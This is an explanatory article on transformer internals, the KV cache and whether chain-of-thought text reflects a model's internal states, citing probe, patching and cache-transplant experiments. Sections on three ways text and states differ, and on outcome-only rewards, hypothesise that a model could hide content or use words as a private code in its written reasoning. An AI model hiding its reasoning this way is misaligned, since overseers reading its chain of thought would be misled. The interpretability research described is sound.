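# Chain-of-Thought Text and the Internal States a Model Reads

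## What does a language model read when it writes the next token?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To produce longer text, a program picks one of these, adds it to the end and runs the network again. In the early 2020s researchers found that models solve hard problems more often if they write out intermediate steps before the answer. This written reasoning is called chain of thought. It is in ordinary words, so a person can read it and may take it for an account of how the model reached its answer. The network's later computation, however, works on vectors (lists of numbers), which contain far more numbers than the network would need only to tell the words apart.

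Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, use two names for the sequence a model writes before its answer. They call it *reasoning tokens* when they mean the input to the model's later computation, and *reasoning text* when they mean what a person reads, by the ordinary meaning of the words. How well the text describes the computation depends partly on what can pass from one step to the next, and the architecture determines much of that.

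### One token through the network

Nearly all current language models descend from the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The original transformer had an encoder that took in the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. Models that only continue a text keep just the decoder, so they are called decoder-only transformers. Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba released in 2025, is a typical example. It has about eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and anyone can download it.

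Text enters such a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3-8B's vocabulary has 151,669 entries, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Suppose the model is working on a problem about apples and has just written "12 − 5 = 7". The token "7" has a position, which is its place in the sequence, and a prefix, which is everything before it, including the prompt. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token in one forward pass, a single run through all its layers.

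The model begins the pass by looking up the token's row in an embedding matrix, which has one row for each vocabulary entry. In Qwen3-8B, each row is a vector of 4,096 numbers. At this stage, every "7" gets the same vector, whatever text it appears in.

The vector then becomes the position's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream and writes to it by adding a vector, so after any layer the stream equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. A layer's addition stays in the stream until another layer cancels it. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and each adds to the stream twice, once from an attention block and once from a feedforward block.

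Attention is the part that moves information between positions. Write $x_t^{l}$ for the vector at position $t$ after layer $l$, with $x_t^{0}$ for the embedding. The following equations rearrange those of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and leave out some rescaling steps. An attention head in layer $l$ first makes three shorter vectors at each position, a query, a key and a value:

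$$q_t^{l} = W_Q^{l}\,x_t^{l-1}, \qquad k_t^{l} = W_K^{l}\,x_t^{l-1}, \qquad v_t^{l} = W_V^{l}\,x_t^{l-1}$$

The matrices $W$ come from training and stay fixed afterwards. The head then compares the query at position $t$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $t$, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

$$a_{t,j}^{l} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le t}\!\left(\frac{q_t^{l}\cdot k_j^{l}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t^{l} = W_O^{l}\sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}^{l}\,v_j^{l}$$

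Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax is a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. With three positions and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first position's value makes up about two thirds of the mixture. The match between query and key determines how much each position contributes, and a different matrix produces the value it contributes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, so a head can select positions based on one kind of information and retrieve another kind from them.

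The sum stops at $t$, so a position can read only itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity. The formula as it stands also does not account for word order. Vaswani and colleagues added a position-dependent pattern to the embeddings to fix this, while Qwen3 rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position.

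Each layer has many attention heads that run in parallel. Qwen3-8B computes 32 queries per position in each layer, and each group of four queries shares one key and one value, so there are eight key-value heads. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream. Then the feedforward block, a small network that processes each position separately, adds its output, and the sum is $x_t^{l}$. For the "7" in the example, attention can bring in information about the "12", the minus sign and the question in the prompt, so a vector that at first represented only the digit may come to represent the fact that seven apples are left.

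By the last layer, $L$, the vector has become something from which the next-token prediction follows directly. The model multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{prefix and token } t) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,x_t^{L}\right)$$

The sampler then draws one token from this distribution, usually after adjusting it. For Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, Alibaba's Qwen team recommends a temperature of 0.6, which means dividing the scores by 0.6 before the softmax and so favours the more likely tokens. It also recommends keeping at most the 20 most likely candidates, and among those only as many as it takes to cover 95% of the probability. If the sampler draws a comma, the comma takes the position after the "7", the model looks up its embedding, and the next pass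 starts at the bottom layer. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) formally expresses the next input embedding as a function of the chosen token and nothing else in the previous output.

The new pass needs keys and values from all earlier positions, in every layer. Because no position ever reads a later one, those vectors do not change as the text grows, and software can save them instead of computing them again. The store is the KV cache, and its contents are the cached states. It grows in proportion to the length of the text, which for models that reason at length is a serious cost in memory. Together with the residual-stream vectors, the cached states make up a model's internal states. (Whether the cache holds anything that the text does not already fix is a separate matter; the saving of labour is why engineers keep it.)

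### What crosses from one position to the next

The superscripts in the equations mean that layer $l$ reads only keys and values made from the output of layer $l-1$, at its own position and earlier ones. In layer 1, those keys and values come straight from the embeddings, so attention can read little more than which words are at which positions. In layer 20, they come from vectors that have been through 19 layers, each of which could draw on earlier positions. But layer 20 cannot read layer 30's output at an earlier position, even though the model has already computed it by the time it writes the next token.

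Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, treated this restriction as a flaw and built a variant without it. In their variant, every layer reads a weighted mixture of all layers' vectors from earlier positions. In one test, a small model was given a list of 100 random moves on a grid and had to work out the final location. The standard transformer reached 68% accuracy and the variant 100%. However, the variant can't process positions in parallel during training, because each position has to wait for the one before it to finish, and the models in general use have kept the restriction.

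By the same equations, the final-layer vector $x_t^{L}$ affects later positions only through the sampled token. The model has no layer $L+1$ to compute keys and values from this vector, so only the unembedding uses it. *Make Every Draft Count* (2026), a paper on faster generation, describes the step from vector to token as a blocking operation, because the model can't compute the next position's vectors until it has sampled the token.

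If the model gives 60% to one continuation and 30% to another, and sampling picks one of them, the new embedding is the same as if the model had been certain. But later steps also read the cached keys and values, which may carry traces of the candidate that wasn't picked. The last layer, $L$, computes its keys and values from the output of layer $L-1$, so only the last layer's own contribution cannot pass directly to later steps.

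Kim (2026) observes in *Which State Should Prediction Read?* that each vector in an ordinary transformer both stores context for later positions and predicts the next token. One design Kim compares gives every token two slots, one for each use. In each layer, the predicting slots read the storing slots before that layer updates them, so nothing reads the top layer's update to the storing slots. When Kim removed that update, the loss (the usual measure of prediction error) did not change.

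In the lower layers, the reading matters a great deal. Kim also restricted every layer of an ordinary 12-layer transformer to reading the nearest 64 positions. The loss rose by 0.36 nats per token, so the correct next token got about 30% less probability on a geometric average.

### How large the internal states are

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and eight key-value heads, according to its technical report. Each key and value contains 128 numbers, according to the configuration file Qwen publishes with the model. The cache therefore stores 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 73,728 numbers for each position, where the 2 counts one key and one value. The released model uses 16 bits per number, so this is close to 1.2 million bits, compared with the roughly 17 bits needed to identify one token out of 151,669.

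| What one position holds in Qwen3-8B | Numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The token's identity | one entry out of 151,669 | about 17 |
| Final-layer vector | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Keys and values in the cache | 73,728 | 1,179,648 |

Over a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, the cache grows by about 1.5 gigabytes, while the token identities fit in about 22 kilobytes, at most about 17 bits per token. With the recommended sampling settings, the model samples each token from at most 20 candidates, so the choice adds no more than 4.3 bits for anyone who already has the probabilities.

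These are storage sizes, and the model may use far less information. The vectors in neighbouring layers overlap, since each layer only adds to what it received. The last few binary digits of most numbers probably make no difference. Many positions are also dispensable. *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that discard most of the cache while a model reasons. A Llama model of eight billion parameters that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 solved 70% of a set of school mathematics problems with its full cache. When limited to 128 positions, it solved 72% with a method that keeps the positions that receive the most attention from recent tokens. The difference is well within the noise of 100 questions and two random seeds. A method that selected positions by the length of their key vectors scored zero at the same limit.

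Later positions can retain information from a discarded position, though. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of records in which later ones replaced earlier ones, then blocked attention to the replaced records and asked about the earlier state. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family as Qwen3-8B, still answered 74% of 600 such questions correctly. The later positions had been computed while the old records were visible, and when the experimenters recomputed them with those records hidden, accuracy fell to 33%. So the 128 positions kept in a trimmed cache may hold a good deal of information about the discarded ones, and the result of Liu and colleagues does not directly measure how much information the model needs.

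The figure of 73,728 also applies to only one family of designs. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes the newer Qwen3.5 models as using full attention in only one layer out of four. The other three use Gated DeltaNet, which folds all earlier positions into a running state of fixed size, so the cache grows much more slowly with each token. OLMo3, another open model, limits three layers out of four to a window of 4,096 tokens. The two restrictions above still apply to both designs. The running state in a layer also comes from the output of the layer below, and the final-layer vector still reaches later positions only through the token.

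### Why models write chains of thought

A chain of thought is the sequence of reasoning tokens between the prompt and the answer. At first, users elicited it by including worked examples or an instruction such as "let's think step by step" in the prompt. Developers now train models to produce it. By default, Qwen3-8B writes its reasoning between two markers, then gives its answer. The reasoning is often much longer than the question, sometimes by thousands of tokens.

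Models write out their reasoning because it improves accuracy. The Qwen3 models performed steadily better across tasks as the team allowed them more tokens for reasoning. One possible reason lies in the architecture. When a result takes all 36 layers to compute, the lower layers of the next pass can't read it directly. Once the model writes the result down, it returns as an embedding at the bottom of the network, where 36 more layers can build on it. There is a limit to what a model can compute without writing down intermediate results.

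The Qwen team trained the larger Qwen3 models in two main stages. It first fine-tuned them on examples of long written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Smaller models in the family learned mostly from the larger ones. Levy and colleagues point out that when the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning tokens don't have to mean what they appear to mean, so long as they help produce that answer. This does not show that their actual and apparent meanings differ in practice, and the first stage encourages the two to match, since it starts the model off with reasoning in ordinary language.

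Many commercial products show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the reasoning tokens. Another model usually writes this summary, which can omit or distort parts of the original. The model producing the answer reads the original tokens, so experiments on how written reasoning relates to internal states need those tokens. Much of this research uses models with open weights, where the cache and the residual stream are also available.

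### Probes, the logit lens and patching

To learn what a vector holds, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the vector, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. If the probe succeeds on examples it has not seen, the vector contains information about that fact. Kim trained linear probes to identify the previous token from the vectors in each layer of the 12-layer transformer. The probe's loss was 2.16 nats at layer 10 and 3.98 at layer 12. Information about the previous token is therefore much harder to extract at the final layer, where the vector is used to predict the next token.

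Ferrando and colleagues discuss two limits of probes. First, a powerful enough probe may learn to compute the fact itself from other information in the vector, so careful studies train a second probe on scrambled labels and compare the results. Second, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. In Kim's case, there is separate evidence on whether the model uses it. Switching off the three heads that attended most to the preceding token raised the loss by 0.300 nats on tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text, compared with 0.018 for heads that attended little to it.

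The logit lens needs no training. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it in one formula. Take the residual-stream vector from a middle layer and treat it as if it were the last:

$$\operatorname{lens}(x_t^{l}) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(x_t^{l})\right)$$

where norm is the same rescaling that the model applies to its final vector. The output is a ranked list of words. If "7" tops the list at layer 25, just after the equals sign in "12 − 5 =", then the vector already favours that answer with eleven layers to go. Applied layer by layer, the lens gives a picture of how a prediction takes shape.

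The method assumes a direction in the vector space means the same thing in every layer, which is roughly true in the later layers but often false in the earlier ones. Any vector produces some ranking of words, so odd words in an early layer may reflect only this mismatch. For some models, little of the lens's output makes sense. Refined versions apply a correction before the unembedding. As *MicroLens* (2026) summarizes it, the tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens, from the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derives its correction from how a small change in the layer affects, on average, the words the model goes on to produce. Even the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and its basic form can name only concepts that correspond to a single token.

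To test whether the model uses what a probe or lens picks up, an experimenter has to change the model's internal states. In patching, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and lets the computation continue. If a vector from a prompt about France, placed in a run on a prompt about Italy, changes the answer from "Italy" to "France", then the vector affects the answer and carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. Patching can also undo damage. Kim corrupted an earlier passage that the model needed for copying, then restored the output of a single head to its uncorrupted value. In the design Kim recommends, this brought back between 23% and 50% of the lost preference for the right token. In some runs of another design it brought back only 9 or 10%, which would have looked like a finding without the comparison showing that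 a random replacement could do about as much.

Patching can also mislead. The replacement state, whether copied from elsewhere or made of zeros or noise, may be unlike any that occurs in normal use, and the resulting behaviour may then be an artefact. Later layers sometimes compensate for a removed state, which makes it look less important than it is. Swapping states between two inputs can reveal only the differences between those inputs, so the choice of the second input matters. A large effect shows that a state matters but not what it represents, so researchers combine patching with probes or a lens.

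In a cache transplant, the experimenter swaps keys and values stored in the model's cache. This method suits written reasoning particularly well because the experimenter can keep every token the same, swap only the vectors stored at those positions, and see whether the model's answer changes.

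## If the text determines the internal states, how can the two differ?

A cache transplant is only worth doing if the same tokens can come with different cached states, which seems impossible because the network computes those states from tokens alone. Two accounts of how transformers work both describe the same equations correctly but seem to disagree on this point. In one, only written tokens pass from one step to the next, while in the other, a great deal of unwritten computation passes too.

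### The whiteboard and the Catalan numbers

Levy and colleagues imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was on entering the room. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word, until the solution is there. The person would write down intermediate results, but might do several calculations mentally for each one and use abbreviations that mean nothing to anyone else, so a visitor could easily misread the board.

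The words on the board stand for the reasoning tokens, and the ten seconds for the limited computation in one forward pass. Levy and colleagues write the process as a function $\mathcal{M}$ that takes the whole sequence so far and returns one more token:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the user's input and $\oplus$ means adding to the end. The function keeps nothing between calls, so Levy and colleagues call the tokens the "sole carrier" of state. On this account, the tokens are the model's only memory, unlike a person's scratchpad, which supplements the memory they already have. They regard the KV cache as a way to save computation, because the model could recompute everything in it from the tokens.

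Their main example is a program for the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in many counting problems. It begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each number after the first comes from all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i}, \qquad 42 = 1\cdot 14 + 1\cdot 5 + 2\cdot 2 + 5\cdot 1 + 14\cdot 1$$

Suppose the program writes one number per call and reads back what it has written. It needs all the earlier numbers to compute 42, but it never writes out the products and sums it uses, so few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of 42.

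Levy and colleagues then change the program in two ways. One version computes two numbers per call and writes only the second, so it reaches 42 in three calls and half the numbers never appear. The other adds 10 to everything it writes and subtracts 10 from everything it reads. Its output is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and after a last subtraction the answer is still 42. This version works as well as the original, but anyone who reads the 15 literally will misunderstand it, because it stands for 5.

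### The objection from keys and values

The writer janus has argued that later positions have access to a model's earlier inner computation. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, by vgel, summarizes the argument. Information moves through a transformer in two ways. The residual stream carries it up through the layers at one position, while keys and values carry it across positions within a layer. To reach a point $n$ layers higher and $m$ positions later, information can make its upward and sideways moves in any order, which gives $\binom{m+n}{n}$ possible routes. That is 20 routes for three layers and three positions, and about $3 \times 10^{22}$ for 20 layers and 100 positions.

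Janus concludes that it is wrong to claim that language models cannot, even in principle, introspect on their earlier states. Experiments such as those in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) are needed to determine whether they do.

The number of routes measures what the architecture permits, but trained weights may leave most of them unused. On every route, a layer can read only what lower layers have produced. The central point follows from the attention equations and doesn't depend on the number of routes. If layer 19 computes something at position 50, layer 20 can read it at position 500, even if no word in between mentions it.

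The whiteboard analogy leaves out the cache, which keeps the vectors a transformer computed at each earlier word so that later positions can read them. The person in the room comes back to the board with no trace of what they thought at each earlier word.

### Why recomputation restores the unwritten results

Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, gives a formal statement that covers both views. Let $s$ be a sequence of $n$ tokens and $w$ the token that comes next. The first part of the result is that adding $w$ leaves the vectors at all earlier positions as they were:

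$$x_i^{l}(s \circ w) = x_i^{l}(s) \qquad \text{for every layer } l \text{ and every } i \le n$$

This is the property that makes caching possible, and it holds because no position reads a later one.

The second part concerns the cache. Write $X_n$ for all the keys and values at the first $n$ positions, in every layer and head. Then two functions, $\varphi$ and $\eta$, which depend only on the model's weights, give the next cache and the scores $z$ for the token after $w$:

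$$X_{n+1} = \varphi(X_n, w), \qquad z(s \circ w) = \eta(X_n, w)$$

If a model starts with an empty cache and processes the tokens one at a time, the tokens alone determine $X_n$. Two runs of the same model on the same prefix therefore have the same cached states everywhere.

The text also determines results that the model never wrote down. Suppose a prompt asks whether 8,633 is prime, the model begins, "Let me check this carefully," and layer 25 has already computed the factors, 89 and 97, at the word "carefully". If an engineer deletes the cache and runs the same tokens through the model again, layer 25 computes the same factors at the same word because it receives the same inputs. Levy and colleagues are therefore right that the cache adds nothing to what the tokens determine, and Janus is also right that later positions can read the factors without recomputing them.

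The two accounts disagree about where one step ends. Levy and colleagues treat a single call of $\mathcal{M}$ as one step that covers the whole sequence, including the work at earlier positions, so only tokens pass from one step to the next. Janus treats the computation at each position as a separate step, so vectors pass from one step to the next. Software without a cache works as Levy and colleagues describe, and adding a cache makes it work as janus describes without changing the output, apart from rounding.

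Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested this on six small models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the most likely token, and every token matched. They call the cache "entirely redundant", which is true in the sense that software can recompute its contents, but the model still needs those contents. They also tried five methods that discard part of the cache without recomputing it, and the output matched the full-cache output on only 5% to 28% of tokens. Token match is a strict measure, since different wording can lead to the same answer, but the result shows that later positions were using what the methods discarded.

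The prefix is the model's whole state, so identical prefixes must lead to identical continuations unless something random intervenes. Pakniyat proves that a model that reads a limited window of text and always picks the most likely token must eventually loop, because there are only finitely many possible windows, and once one recurs, so does everything after it. Hidden memory outside the text could break the loop. The proof doesn't explain why real models sometimes start looping after a few sentences. For GPT-2, the number of possible windows has more than 4,800 digits, so such early repetition must come from the weights.

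The internal states can still hold much more than a person gathers from the words. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but most people don't see them when they read it. The prefix likewise determines the cached states, but through a function with billions of parameters that nobody can work through by reading.

### The same sentence after two prompts

The whole prefix determines the cached states, and the reasoning text is only part of that prefix. For example, one prompt describes a trip "by train for £30 or by bus for £12", and a second prompt is identical except that it has "boat" instead of "bus". We assume that each of these words is one token, so the prompts have the same length $n$. After both prompts, the model writes, "The second option is cheaper."

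Compare the two runs at the word "option", position $t$. Its embedding and its rotation are the same in both, and the first layer makes its keys and values from nothing else. So the first-layer keys and values at "option" are identical. (If the prompts had different lengths, the rotation would change the keys but not the values.)

The runs separate when the first layer's attention reads the earlier positions. Its output has one part from the prompt and one from the sentence so far:

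$$\text{output}_t^{1} = W_O^{1}\Bigg(\sum_{j \le n} a_{t,j}^{1}\,v_j^{1} \;+\; \sum_{n < j \le t} a_{t,j}^{1}\,v_j^{1}\Bigg)$$

The prompt's part can differ because "bus" and "boat" have different values. The sentence's part can also differ, even though its values are the same in both runs, because the weights must sum to one. If the query matches the key for "boat" better than the key for "bus", every other position gets less weight in the "boat" run.

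A toy example with two positions, where each value is a single number, shows both effects. Suppose "option" has a value of 6 and a score of 0 for itself. If the other word is "bus", with a value of 4 and a score of 0, each word gets a weight of one half and the output is 5. If it is "boat", with a value of 2 and a score of 1.1, the weights are about 0.75 for "boat" and 0.25 for "option", and the output is about 3.

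The first layer adds this output to the residual stream, so the vectors at "option" now differ between the two runs. The second layer computes its keys and values from those vectors, so its keys and values can differ too, as can those of every layer above. Later positions that attend to "option" may therefore get information about a bus in one run and a boat in the other. A person can work out which is meant from the prompt, but not from the sentence alone.

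This shows only that the states *can* differ. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prefixes almost surely give different final-layer vectors at the last position. The result holds when training starts from random weights and takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps. For any two prefixes, the squared distance between the resulting vectors is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. This one isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of weights makes an attention head pick out the first token where the prefixes differ. With probability one, random starting weights fall outside the set where the distance is zero, and the gradient steps do not move them into it.

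Computers round numbers, so the proof does not strictly apply to them. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in a range of models and found no two with the same last-position vector in any layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two of these vectors was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) likewise found no collisions in any layer of LLaMA-3 and Qwen models. Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the vectors in one layer of a small GPT-2 model. Their method needs the vectors at every position, but the proof implies that the last vector alone identifies the whole prefix.

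A difference of 0.001 may have no effect on what the model does, and the theorem does not distinguish useful traces from useless ones. There is evidence that some traces matter. For example, *MEMENTO* (2026) reports a 15-point drop in accuracy when summaries kept their exact wording but lost the cached states computed from the material they summarized.

That loss is consistent with the earlier result on recomputation, because the recomputation that produced it hid part of the prefix. The same thing can happen in a long conversation when software drops the oldest text to make room. ExTenebrisLucet, jmbollenbacher and colleagues (2026) discussed the effect on the cache in a thread on X that included janus. If the software recomputes the cache from the remaining text, the new states lack the information that the old ones drew from the dropped text. If it keeps the old states, later steps can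 still use that information. In informal tests on Qwen models, participants found that small shifts changed the values very little. Reusing the trimmed cache, however, made the output collapse into one repeated word, and recomputing the values fixed the problem.

### What the sampled token adds

Pakniyat's equation for the next cache has only two inputs, the existing state and the token $w$. Suppose the model is partway through a problem and assigns a 60% probability to "divide" as the next word and 30% to "factor". The prefix determines those probabilities but not which word is picked, because the sampler uses a random number from outside the network. Once "factor" is in the sequence, later positions can read which word was picked. The choice of "factor" carries about 1.7 bits of information, while "divide" would have carried about 0.7.

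Levy and colleagues include the random seed in the call to $\mathcal{M}$, which makes the draw predictable too. For anyone without the seed, and for the network itself, the written token is the only record of the draw. A user's next message or a web search result also adds tokens that the earlier states did not determine.

If the program always takes the most likely token, the prefix determines the new token, and an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing new from it. Writing the token can still help the model, because it gives the lower layers a result that they could not have read from the cache.

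### Rounding

The argument that the text determines the states holds only if arithmetic is exact. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. But adding the two ones first gives 2, and 2,048 + 2 is 2,050. Software that reads cached states and software that recomputes them often add the same numbers in different orders, so the states they use can differ.

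These tiny discrepancies can change a token when two candidates are almost tied, and everything after that token may then differ. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three models on school mathematics problems with and without the cache, for up to 128 tokens per answer. With 16-bit numbers, the two versions diverged in every case. With 32-bit numbers, no tokens changed.

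*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) compared reused and recomputed states on tasks where a model calls software tools over several turns. Qwen2.5-7B took a different course in 37.4% of episodes with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with weights compressed to four bits. On separate mathematics problems, some answers became wrong and others became right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. Qasim and colleagues probably saw no differences because their runs were only 30 tokens long, leaving few chances for a near tie, though the programs also differed.

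Strictly, the prefix fixes the cached states only for a given program that does its arithmetic in a given order. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that when the starting cache was restored, each way of running the model reproduced its own output exactly. The remaining differences between them are rounding noise, so they can't account for results that are in the cache but not in the text.

### Three ways for text and states to differ

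*The states can hold content that the text leaves out.* This happens in the Catalan program that writes only every second number, and it would happen in a model that had found 89 and 97 while writing "Let me check this carefully." The text can be correct and still be incomplete. Levy and colleagues call the belief that it must be complete "the misconception of completeness". A probe may be able to find the missing content, since it is in the vectors.

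*Later steps can use something other than what the words stress.* Levy and colleagues give no Catalan program for this case, but one is easy to write. The formula $C_n = \binom{2n}{n}/(n+1)$ gives any Catalan number directly. A program could count how many numbers it has written, put that count into the formula as $n$, and ignore the numbers themselves. With five numbers on the page, it would compute 252 / 6 = 42.

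The counting program's output would be identical to the original program's, and most readers would assume that 42 came from the numbers before it. An experimenter could tell the two programs apart by changing the 14 to 15. The original would write 44, while the counting program would still write 42. In the same way, a language model might write at length about ticket prices when its answer depends on a remark in the prompt about seasickness. A probe might find both the prices and the remark in the states, so an experimenter would have to change one or the other to find out which the answer depends on.

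*The model can use a word in a sense no reader would give it.* Even a careful person with the complete text would misread the output of the Catalan program that adds 10 to everything. Levy and colleagues suggest that when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the phrase might be a code for something else. Their program proves that text can work this way, but they built it to do so. They also suggest that real models may tend to build on words according to their usual meanings, because they are trained on huge amounts of ordinary language and a private code would take extra computation to write and read.

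## Can the same words carry different internal states?

The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues leaves open whether differences in internal states affect a model's answers. Testing this requires two runs with the same words but different vectors. *MEMENTO*, which Microsoft Research published in April 2026 as a method for saving memory, includes such an experiment.

### A summary with and without its source

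The Microsoft team trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and to write a short summary after each one. In the training data, blocks average about 1,150 tokens and summaries 194. Once a summary is complete, the software removes the block's keys and values from the cache, and the model continues from the prompt and the summaries. In one example, Qwen3-32B works on arithmetic sequences that start at 4 and contain both 24 and 34. It reasons about the conditions at length in the first block, then writes in the summary that the common difference must be 1, 2, 5 or 10.

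The model computes the summary's cached states while it can still read the block. To test whether this matters, the team ran one trained version of Qwen3-8B in two ways. In the normal condition, the model writes a summary while it can read the prompt, the earlier summaries and the whole block. The software then removes the block and keeps the summary's keys and values.

In the restart condition, the model writes the summary in the same way, with the block in view. The software then discards the entire cache and runs the prompt and all the summaries so far through the model again, without the blocks. The summary's tokens stay the same, but their keys and values are now computed from the prompt and the summaries alone.

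The team tested both conditions on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Accuracy was 66.1% in the normal condition and 50.8% with restarts.

The words are identical only at the moment of each restart. After that, the model reads different states, so the next block it writes and its summary of that block may also differ. Math problems in the training data typically have about nine blocks, so the 15.3-point gap probably reflects several restarts per problem.

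The normal figure averages 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems (1,920 in total), while the restart figure averages only eight (240 in total). With 240 attempts, the standard error is about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap on these problems. But 30 problems and one model provide only weak evidence of how large the gap would be for other problems or models.

Lost content may also be only part of the explanation. In training, the model always computed its summaries' states with the block in view, so it was never trained to continue from summaries computed without it. Accuracy could fall because these states are unfamiliar, even if the missing content would not have helped. Still, the recomputed states are meaningful, because they are what the model computes when it reads the prompt and summaries as plain text. Training a second model with restarts could help separate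 the two explanations by showing how much of the gap remains. Until then, the 15 points are best read as the combined effect of lost content and unfamiliar states.

### Five digits the summary does not mention

The team also tested directly whether a summary's internal states contain information from the block that the summary's words omit. They took existing reasoning traces on AIME 2025 problems, inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block, and ran the text through the model with block removal switched on. The summaries were already part of the traces, so their wording did not depend on the passcode.

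The team then trained a probe to predict each digit from the keys and values at a summary's positions, using 15,000 samples per model. No passcode appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorizing passcodes. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

| Summary and layers the probe reads | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Second summary, 4th layer | 51.6% | 53.8% |
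| Second summary, last layer | 64.9% | 68.7% |
| Second summary, both layers | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third summary, 4th layer | 10.8% | 12.8% |
| Third summary, last layer | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| Third summary, both layers | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The second summary covers the block with the passcode, and the probe recovered roughly two digits out of three from its states. The third summary comes after the software has removed that block, so its positions cannot attend to the passcode. Probe accuracy on its states was still 26.7% in the smaller model and 23.0% in the larger one. As a control, the team probed the first summary, which comes before the passcode, and accuracy was exactly at chance.

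These figures are per digit. If errors on different digits were independent, the probe would get the whole passcode right about 12% of the time from the 8B model's second summary, and about once in 700 attempts from the third.

The differences between layers fit the route the digits must take. They pass from the block into the second summary, and from there into the third, either directly or through the text in between. Each move takes at least one layer under the attention equations, so the third summary's keys and values cannot contain the digits before layer 3. At the fourth layer, the probe barely beats chance on the third summary but already recovers half the digits from the second, which is only one move from the block.

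The team repeated the test on a toy transformer with four layers, trained to keep a running total of random digits. The signal weakened with distance but was still 1.3 times chance seven blocks later. It stayed about the same as training raised accuracy from 77% to 95%, so the team concluded that the leak comes from the architecture and not from learning. This is plausible, but the comparison began with a model that already solved most of its problems, not with an untrained network. The running totals also reveal something about the digits, so some of the signal may have come through the text.

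The probe shows that unwritten content reaches a summary's states. It doesn't show that the model uses this content, because the passcode is useless for solving the mathematics problem. The restart experiment shows an effect on accuracy but can't identify the content responsible.

### One vector from a chain of thought

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested what a single vector can do. They gave each model two prompts for each question in GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems with 1,319 test questions. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and the other for only the final number. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without, while Qwen 2.5 7B solved 89.2% and 19.8%.

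They saved the residual-stream vectors at every position of the written reasoning. Then they ran the prompt that asks for a bare answer, replaced the vector at its last position with a saved vector from the same layer, and let the model continue. They did this for each reasoning token in about half of the layers.

At least one of these patches led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen. The success rate of individual patches is more informative, because a chain of thought of 200 tokens allows more than 3,000 patches in Llama and only one has to succeed. That rate ranged from 18.2% at layer 5 to 32.7% at layer 17 in Llama, and from 24.4% at layer 7 to 35.3% at the last layer in Qwen.

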